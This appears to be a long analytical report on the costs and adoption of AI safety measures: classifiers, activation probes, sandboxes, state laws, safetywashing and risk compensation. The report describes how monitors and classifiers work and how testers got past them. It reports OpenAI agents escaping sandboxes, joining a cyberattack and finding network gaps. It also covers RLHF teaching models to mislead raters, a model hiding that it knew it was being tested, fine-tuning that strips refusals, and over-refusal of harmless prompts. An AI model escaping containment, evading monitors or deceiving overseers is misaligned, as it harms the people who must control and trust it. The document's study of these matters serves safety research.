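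Averages can also hide losses that customers would notice. In a version with 7 billion parameters, the average score fell by less than one point, but the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. The model also refused 22% of harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, up from 5% before safety training. Without training on harmless examples, it would have refused 48%. A company could find a negligible drop on the usual reasoning tests and still lose customers to a rival whose chatbot refuses fewer harmless questions.

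### Adding alignment data during pretraining

These methods all change a model after pretraining, but Tice and colleagues tried to influence it during pretraining. Pretraining text includes much discussion of dangerous AI, from science fiction to safety research, and they suspected that models learn from it how an AI is supposed to behave. To test this, they trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text. For some models, they added millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well or badly.

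The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers or to the AI itself. The researchers had based the artificial documents on some of the scenarios and held back the rest as a check.

| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
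|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The difference persisted after all the models had gone through the same safety and helpfulness training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action in 34% of the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

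The safer models averaged 45% on seven tests of ability, down from 49%, or 47% if the researchers added the documents only near the end of pretraining. They trained each version only once, so part of this difference could be chance. Adding the documents late worked nearly as well and would let a developer apply the method to an existing model without repeating the rest of its pretraining.

Tice and colleagues argue that developers are more likely to use a safety technique if it is simple to implement and does little harm to performance. Their technique needs no new algorithm, change to the model's design or filtering of existing text. A developer that already chooses its training data would only have to add documents.

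The experiment doesn't test whether developers would do this. It also provides little evidence about the most capable models, because the researchers used small ones and did not include the kind of reinforcement learning that produced R1. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task. If developers do adopt the method, its simplicity will probably have mattered more than performance, since the method made the models slightly less capable in these tests.

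## AI safeguards in deployment: costs, commitments and incidents

A safeguard that checks a model's traffic adds to the cost of every request, while a developer pays for a training method only once. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for one such safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In January 2025 the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, and a year later a redesigned version added about 0.8%. Anthropic began using them with the public between those dates, before it had made them cheap.

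### The first classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a written list of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. They had a model without safety training write example questions and answers of both kinds, then trained two classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks Claude's answer as it is being written. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates the chance that the finished answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if that chance gets too high.

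An early version was robust but unusable, because it refused about 44% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get past it and obtain detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

The team then expanded the list of permitted topics, adjusted the thresholds and switched to smaller classifiers. With the new version, fewer than 5% of a large set of automated attacks succeeded, compared with 86% against Claude alone. Refusals of ordinary conversations rose by only 0.38 percentage points, although the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

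Both figures are estimates. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The researchers calculated the 23.7% by applying each classifier's cost per token to a sample of real traffic, assuming that Anthropic would run the classifiers efficiently.

### How a cascade and a probe cut the cost

The first classifiers checked an answer without the request that prompted it, and testers found ways to exploit that. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with a single one that checks both together. It was harder to bypass but cost 50% more to run.

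They brought the cost down with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. The cheap one can afford many false alarms, because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and a fraction f of conversations needs both, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂

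The first classifier cost about a third as much per request as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the second costs 1 per request, the average cost per request is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The first classifier accounts for about 77% of that, so it was the obvious place to look for further savings.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe, a small classifier that reads Claude's own activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Claude has to compute these anyway to write its answer, whereas a separate classifier has to process the conversation all over again. The final system works in four steps:

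1. As Claude processes each token, the probe multiplies the activations by weights that it learned in training and adds up the results. A high total suggests harmful content.
2. The system keeps a running average of these scores that gives the most weight to recent tokens, so a single odd word rarely sets off an alarm.
3. If the average passes a threshold, the system sends the conversation to a larger classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.
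4. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

The training data labelled whole conversations as harmful or harmless, but a harmful conversation can begin harmlessly. The researchers therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, so that it would not learn to flag harmless openings.

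In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Because the first check uses almost no compute and only 5.5% of traffic goes to the second, the formula gives an average compute of about 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. This matches the saving they report.

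| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Testers' attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Anthropic's reported 40-fold reduction in compute compares the final system with the single classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the old pair, the reduction is about 29-fold. Cascades and probes account for only part of the reduction, because a newer classifier and faster software had already cut the single classifier's compute use by a factor of three.

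The paper doesn't give the new overhead as a share of Claude's running cost, but a rough calculation is possible:

23.7% × 0.035 ≈ 0.8%

This assumes that the old pair in the table had the same overhead as the January 2025 system. The two were similar but not identical, and they guarded different versions of Claude. If the true figure were three times as high, it would still be only about 2.5%.

The fall in refusals is less impressive than it first looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but they also found that the old pair refused only 0.073% of traffic and that both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system ran on real traffic and recorded what it would have blocked.

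The cheapest system also seems at least as hard to break as the old pair, though the testers found too few weaknesses to be sure. At the old pair's rate, they would have found three or four on average in 198,000 attempts, but about one time in nine they would have found one or none by chance.

### The commitment came before the low cost

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promises stronger safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Sharma and colleagues say they built the classifiers as part of that policy's commitments. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the classifiers running, and described the extra computing they needed as moderate. It hadn't shown that its models were dangerous enough to require them, but explained that "we were unable to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards"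 (quoted in Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). ASL-3 is the policy's name for the stricter level.

Anthropic therefore deployed the classifiers under a commitment while their overhead was still fairly high, and cut it to a low level afterwards. The exact overhead in May 2025 isn't public and may have been below 23.7%. But Cunningham and colleagues, who include several of the original developers, wrote that the first version's overhead and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. In the threshold example, almost no users would adopt a safeguard with that much overhead.

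Anthropic did have something to gain from the safeguards, because its own policy barred it from releasing Opus 4 without them if the model might need them. Spending up to a quarter more on computing may have seemed a small expense compared with losing a product launch.

In 2026, Anthropic was using a classifier with an overhead of about 1%. That figure doesn't explain why the company adopted classifiers, because the overhead fell through innovation that an obligation had prompted. This resembles the weaker forms of the Porter hypothesis, since the innovation made compliance much less burdensome without making it profitable.

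The policy may not be an entirely separate cause either. A company that worries more about weapons will probably write a stricter policy and accept costlier safeguards, some of which it would have accepted without a policy. The timing still suggests that the policy mattered, because Anthropic turned on the classifiers with the first model for which it couldn't rule out the danger, months before the classifiers' cost fell.

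Public commitments continued to affect Anthropic's classifiers after they became cheap to run. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its outside testers combined. The company reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met the goal in October, three months early, with an automated system.

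### Probes at Google and Reflection AI

Google uses probes in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained theirs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. Checking every request with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of running Gemini. Their best probes were about as accurate as a language model doing the same job, and over 10,000 times cheaper. If the language model doubled the running cost, such a probe would add about 0.01%.

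Although the probes were cheap, they were difficult to deploy. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging the scores dilutes the effect of a few dangerous words among thousands of harmless ones. Training on long prompts would have cost over ten times as much, so the researchers instead designed probes that score a prompt by its most suspicious part. This design work was part of the probes' development tax.

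Google's researchers also tested a cascade that uses the probe's result when the score is very high or very low and sends uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster Gemini model. With the language model checking about 8% of prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. In a separate comparison, a cascade outperformed the language model at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Neither the probes nor the cascade did much to stop attackers who kept adapting their requests to get past the defence.

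In November 2026, a month after a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks, researchers at Reflection AI described a more elaborate probe for Beam, the company's 501-billion-parameter model (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current token. The researchers trained it on more than a million labelled passages from agents at work and compared it with a monitor that used another language model, Kimi K3, to read the text. With both set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless examples, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the text monitor caught 72.7%.

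With 64 people using Beam at once, the probe reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6%, but that figure doesn't include the extra processor the probe ran on. One extra processor would add 12.5% to a company's hardware if it served a model from eight processors, and 1.6% if it used 64.

Alfano and colleagues name three problems that keep developers from adopting probes widely. Probes alone tend to be less accurate than language models. They also often can't tell a harmful request from the harmless reply that follows it. The third problem, the only one that has much to do with running costs, is that companies need to build probes into the software that runs their models but had no openly available way to do so.

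| Developer | Safeguard | Use | Reported running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probe, then a classifier | Claude traffic, for weapons | About 0.8% (calculated above) |
| Google | Probes | Public versions of Gemini, for cyberattacks | Under 1/10,000 of a language-model monitor |
| OpenAI | Activation classifiers, then automated investigators | Training and testing of its most capable models with tools | About 20% of the computing monitored |
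| Reflection AI | Probe with a running memory | Tests on Beam, for cyberattacks | 0.6% of output speed, plus one processor |

The table includes only developers that have published technical details, so it can't show how common these safeguards are across the industry. The cost figures also measure different things. OpenAI's system costs far more than the others because it investigates what agents do over long sessions, and its low-cost first stage is only a small part of that work.

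### Monitors that turn activations into text

A probe gives only a score, but Anthropic has also developed tools that describe in words what a model's activations represent. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The second copy can rebuild the activation more accurately when the description preserves more information. Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

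Saving money has little to do with why Anthropic wants such monitors. Developers have relied on reading models' written reasoning, but Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this may stop working as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

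Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are also likely to cost much more to run than probes, since a model as large as Claude has to write a passage about each activation it examines. A company would have to limit them to a small share of its traffic, perhaps traffic that a probe had already flagged.

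### A safeguard that saves users time

Coding agents are AI systems that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Some agents ask permission before each risky step, but programmers who see many requests a day start approving them without reading them. A sandbox sets limits in advance. The agent can work freely in one project folder and contact approved websites, and it has to ask only before going beyond those limits.

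In October 2025 Anthropic reported that sandboxing Claude Code, its coding agent, had cut permission requests by 84% among its own staff. For a programmer who gets 100 requests a day and spends ten seconds on each, that would save 14 minutes a day. The sandbox also makes it harder for an attacker who takes control of the agent to steal files or damage other systems. It is therefore a bundled safety measure, and users notice the time saved on the first day.

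How much time a sandbox saves depends on what the programmer would otherwise do. Claude Code also has a setting that skips all permission requests. A sandbox saves no time compared with that setting, and may waste some when it blocks a step that the agent needs. The programmers who take the most risk therefore have little time-saving reason to switch to a sandbox. Anthropic's figure describes its own staff and doesn't measure how many customers turned the sandbox on.

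### What OpenAI adopted after its agents escaped

Sandboxing can also delay training. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment in July 2026 and that hundreds took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

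*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's new safeguards. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. It also separated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its own internal networks, and said that all these measures had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

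The new controls soon failed. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

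The pause ended on 1 October. Frontier training now runs without access to the live internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways for agents on separate tasks to communicate.

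None of these measures makes a model more capable, and an agent that trains on a stored copy of the web may even learn less about using the real one. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in a period of roughly ten weeks, though neither stopped all of OpenAI's research. Leike called this kind of delay a time-to-deployment tax, and OpenAI accepted it while competing with Anthropic and Google. The company did benefit privately, since isolation also protects its own networks from its agents, but a performance gain can't explain its decisions.

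OpenAI gave two reasons for the August measures: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra, then still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's voluntary safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that the policy commits OpenAI to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

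OpenAI restricted its agents immediately after the July incident, but didn't conclude that Astra might be at the Critical level until 7 August. The incident therefore explains the first restrictions better than the finding about Astra does. The finding explains why OpenAI later extended its monitoring from training and evaluation to every use of Astra with tools.

After the finding, some of Astra's training and evaluation continued under the new controls, while much of the rest stayed paused. OpenAI had said only that Astra "may" be at the Critical level, and it decides for itself when its promise applies. Voluntary commitments seem to have influenced both OpenAI and Anthropic, but each company could interpret its own commitments.

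### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws on the safety of the most capable AI models.

| State | In effect from | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | 15 days | Publish a safety framework; protect whistleblowers |
| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours | Publish a safety framework |
| Illinois | January 2027 | – | Duties similar to the other two; annual independent audits from 2028 |

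The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audits as the first that any state has required of large frontier developers. European Union law also requires these developers to adopt a safety policy. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for that purpose and keeps its separate Preparedness Framework partly for cases in which its practices go beyond what the law requires.

The state laws mostly require developers to disclose their safety practices and don't tell them which safeguards to use. A company could comply without running a classifier or a probe, as long as it hadn't promised to run one. But California can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. This gives voluntary commitments some legal force, though it could also encourage companies to promise less.

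New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that the fine for a first violation is up to $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of a covered company's revenue. In the threshold model, a fine that small would make little difference to a company considering a safeguard with 20% overhead. Lawsuits and reputational damage could cost the company far more.

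### Cost, commitment, incident or law?

Law is the weakest explanation for the safeguards described here. Anthropic deployed its classifiers in May 2025, before the state laws in California, New York and Illinois existed. When OpenAI stopped training, California's law was in force but didn't require a pause, and the other two hadn't taken effect. Companies may have acted partly because they expected regulation, which is hard to rule out from the dates alone.

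Commitments and incidents fit the dates better, and they seem to work differently. A commitment can lead a company to act before anyone is harmed, as Anthropic did, but only against dangers it foresaw. Anthropic's classifiers block help with weapons and would not have stopped agents from leaving a test environment. An incident makes a particular danger hard to ignore and can justify almost any expense for a while, but companies tend to fix only the failure they have just seen. OpenAI spent heavily on isolation after July, and an agent still got through a different gap in September. OpenAI also acknowledged in its technical report on the July attack that it could have responded sooner to some early signs, so a danger may have to become quite visible before companies respond.

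Cost had less influence on whether these companies adopted a safeguard than on how they built it and how much of their traffic it covers. Even OpenAI, which was willing to spend about 20%, runs cheap activation classifiers first and saves its expensive investigators for suspicious cases. If a company spends 20% of its running costs on monitoring, a monitor that costs as much to run as the model could check only a fifth of its traffic. A cascade that costs a fiftieth as much could check all the traffic for 2% of running costs, leaving most of the monitoring budget for closer investigation.

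All of this evidence comes from a few large companies that publish a lot about safety. They have money to spend, reputations to protect and safety staff who can argue for expensive measures. Cost may well matter more to smaller developers, which have fewer of these reasons to pay for a safeguard. Smaller developers also publish less, so a safeguard they rejected as too expensive would probably leave no public record. A better test would be whether other developers isolate their training from the internet before they suffer an incident like OpenAI's. If they do, one company's accident can change how its rivals behave, even when the safeguard doesn't improve their performance.

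## How tying safety to performance can weaken safety

Counting the companies that use a safety method can overstate how much safer AI has become. Some companies may use only the part that improves performance, or take more risks because they feel protected. A more capable model can also score better on safety tests without being safer. If companies all choose the cheapest methods, those methods may fail together.

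### Keeping the performance and dropping the protection

The most debated method is RLHF, which can make a model more useful whether or not the developer also trains it to refuse harmful requests. Customers can also remove refusals that a developer has put in. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service, for less than 20 cents. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Training on ordinary harmless data also weakened the refusals, though less, so customers who only want better performance can make a model less safe by accident.

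Critics also argue that RLHF hides a model's failures while making it more profitable. The method rewards answers that raters approve of, and raters can't always tell a correct answer from a convincing one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with difficult reading questions and programming tasks. RLHF made the models better at persuading people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks.

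In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) expect this problem to grow as models become more skilled than the people rating them. A model that had learned to behave well only during training could also earn good ratings while keeping its other tendencies. Companies would still have reason to use RLHF, because it makes an erratic pretrained model usable and reduces insults and other behaviour that would embarrass the companies.

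Defenders of RLHF answer that deployed models would be more dangerous without it. A model trained only to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests, and InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, was more truthful than GPT-3. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, argued in his 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time because training on example answers worked nearly as well. If he was right, companies would have released their chatbots anyway, with less protection.

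That answer is persuasive for any model that a company would release with or without RLHF. It is weaker if RLHF made chatbots good enough to sell sooner, since an unreleased model can't harm the public. The critics and defenders could also both be right about different harms. RLHF can reduce the failures that raters notice, such as abuse and obvious falsehoods, without reducing the ones they miss, so a fall in visible failures would be weak evidence of a fall in the rest.

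### Capability gains that look like safety

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave that name to presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety. To see how easily it could happen, they compared models' scores on safety tests with their general ability. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, giving the most weight to whatever best separated the models. They then calculated

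capabilities correlation = rank correlation between capability score and safety score

A correlation of 100% means the two scores rank the models in the same order, and −100% means they rank them in the opposite order. Every safety score was adjusted so that higher meant safer.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
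| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its refusals | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

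For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A company could improve its scores on those benchmarks just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues also point out that Google DeepMind reported part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety result, although the test's creators had included that part only to check whether models understood the questions.

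If a method raises a model's score on both a reasoning test and TruthfulQA, the developer may have measured one gain in capability twice. A convincing claim of a negative safety tax therefore requires a gain on a safety test where better reasoning alone wouldn't raise the score.

The "around half" figure depends on which tests count as safety tests. Ren and colleagues included GPQA, a graduate-level science test, because its creators hoped it would help research on supervising AI systems that know more than people do. Few companies would present a science exam score as evidence of safety. A quality that correlates highly with performance can also still matter for safety, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that such qualities will probably improve without special effort as models grow.

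Later work partly confirms their findings. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and set aside eight benchmarks that separated the models poorly or ranked them unreliably. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability scores than with scores on other tests with the same label. But more capable models did worse on the privacy and unsafe behaviour tests, so a company couldn't pass off a capability gain as progress on privacy or safe behaviour.

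BBQ is a bias test that can end up measuring reasoning. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and both mistakes lower its accuracy score equally. Desai and colleagues found that this score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new models.

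The format of a test also affected the rankings. Tests in which another AI model judged the answers produced more similar rankings than tests that measured the same quality. Some of the overlap between safety and capability may therefore come from similar question formats.

Tests of what AI agents do give a different picture. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared models' general knowledge with their behaviour, again using rank correlations:

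| Outcome | Models from 2024–25 | Larger group of about 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at customer-service tasks | +0.60 | Not measured |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 |

More knowledgeable models completed more tasks but weren't consistently safer. However, the two safety results changed considerably when Wang and colleagues added models, so neither is reliable on its own. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents take unsafe options, also reports little relationship between safety and general language ability, with a correlation of about 0.10.

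But a test about agents can reward capability. In R-Judge, models decide whether records of agents' actions are unsafe, and their main scores correlated at 0.76 with their scores on a broad knowledge test. The test is also easy to game. Wang and colleagues calculated that a model that called every record unsafe would have outscored five of the 21 models tested.

These studies suggest that safetywashing is easier with tests of what a model knows, such as moral norms or facts, than with tests of what it does, especially whether it refuses harmful requests. But refusal tests measure only part of safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 models' answers to eight safety benchmarks and found that a single safety score explained only 47% of the differences between models. Three separate scores, for strictness in refusing, truthfulness and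 handling of harm in context, explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A company that published only a refusal score could make an untruthful model look safe, and customers might find the model frustrating to use.

### Safer systems and riskier use

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. In one of the best-measured cases, a Munich taxi company fitted part of its fleet with anti-lock brakes in the 1980s. These brakes keep the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. Aschenbrenner and Biehl tracked the taxis over three years and 747 accidents, and found that those with the new brakes crashed about as often as the others. Drivers with anti-lock brakes took sharper turns and caused more near misses, according to observers who didn't know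 which brakes each taxi had. When the company later made drivers pay part of the repair costs, accidents fell across the fleet.

Drivers don't always respond this way. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that greater seat belt use in the United States reduced deaths, with no significant sign that people drove more carelessly. A plausible reason for the difference is that better brakes let a taxi driver go faster, while a seat belt doesn't help anyone arrive sooner. If so, risk compensation is a particular concern for safety measures that also improve performance.

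Suppose a filter cuts serious misuse of an AI model from four cases per million risky requests to one. If the company then lets the model answer three times as many of these requests, misuse falls only from four cases to three. If it allows six times as many, misuse rises to six. Anthropic's classifiers allowed the company to release Claude Opus 4 under its own policy, so their total effect on risk includes any dangers from the release as well as the attacks they blocked.

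Competition can add to this effect. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled companies that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. In the basic version, company i's expected payoff is

uᵢ = σqᵢ − (1 − σ)dᵢ − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

Here σ is the chance that no company causes a disaster. Company i's chance of winning the race, qᵢ, is its share of the companies' total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster, and company i loses dᵢ if there is one. It buys Xₛ units of computing for safety and Xₚ for performance, at a price of r per unit. Extra performance therefore helps only the company that buys it, while extra safety also protects its rivals.

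The company's performance p and its odds of avoiding a disaster s are

p = BXₚ^β and s = AXₛ^α / p^θ

A and B measure how productive the company is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The most important number is θ, the safety tax, which measures how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance improves. It is negative if better performance makes the system easier to keep safe.

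When the companies are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if θ is above it. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a price cut leads a company to double its spending on both safety and performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If those odds were nine to one, its chance of causing a disaster falls from 10% to about 8.5% when θ is 0.5, but rises to about 11.7% when θ is 1.5. In the second case, the company becomes more dangerous despite spending twice as much on safety, because the increase in performance raises the risk more than the extra safety spending lowers it.

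A safeguard that saved computing power would act partly like a cut in the price of computing power. If θ were high, companies might use the saving to improve performance and lose some of the protection the safeguard had added. But Jensen and colleagues did not model such a safeguard, and nobody has good estimates of θ.

The model's other assumptions also limit what it can predict. It assumes that companies choose once, at the same time, and know everything about one another. It also assumes that computing is the only input, the prize is fixed, and nobody can enter or leave the race. Its power laws have reasonable experimental support for performance but much less for safety. The equations were too complex to solve exactly, so Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer for many combinations of values instead of proving them.

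They also found that a small discount for one company can reduce safety by pushing its rivals to cut corners, while a very large discount makes disaster unlikely because the favoured company no longer has to race. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the three researchers, suggests that discounts for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work better than general price changes.

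A company may also do less for safety because another company has to do more. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. Both companies invest in safety and performance, and they share the revenue, which rises as either improves. The table shows an example from the paper in which the companies have the same costs and split the revenue equally.

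| | No rule | Specialist must reach 0.4 | Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety investment | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Safety added by the specialist | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Developer's profit | 0.375 | 0.388 | 0.438 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.375 | 0.228 | 0.438 |

A weak safety rule that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe than no rule at all. The developer knows that the specialist must reach a safety level of 0.4 before it can sell anything, so the developer stops investing in safety and leaves that work to the specialist. Rules on both companies prevent this. They also raise both companies' profits, because each can invest knowing that the other will invest too.

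Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak rule backfires in this way whenever costs follow the quadratic form they assumed and both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. If customers paid nothing for safety, neither company would invest in it without a rule, so a rule couldn't lower safety. A rule on the developer alone doesn't backfire. Neither does a rule that requires more safety than the market provides, unless it is so strict that the companies abandon the product.

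The model assumes that regulators can measure safety on a single scale and that everyone obeys them. It also assumes that the specialist can only add to the safety it receives, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards, as Qi and colleagues found. A hospital supplier might be unable to repair an AI model whose developer had neglected safety, however much the supplier spent. Real developers also have reputations to protect and many customers with different needs, so they probably wouldn't cut their safety spending to zero. The model is better evidence that the incentive exists than of how large its effect would be.

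### Cheap protections that fail together

Companies often use several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose three methods each fail 10% of the time. If they fail for unrelated reasons, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time, but if they all fail because of the same weakness, the figure is still 10%. In the second case, adding a method that fails 30% of the time for an unrelated reason would reduce the risk to 3%. Adding another method with the same weakness wouldn't reduce it, even if that method had no drawbacks.

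Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven training methods and proposals. They considered whether each might fail because developers wouldn't pay its safety tax, and whether it might fail under six other conditions:

- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes harmful behaviour in general.
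- Checking an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

The last column counts how many of these six could defeat each method, according to their summary table.

| Method | How it works | Safety tax | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate answers | Low | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI model rates answers | Low | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Low | 6 |
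| Representation engineering | Researchers alter internal activations linked to ideas such as honesty | Low to moderate | 2 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | Uncertain | 5 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | High | 0, with 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results | High | 1 |

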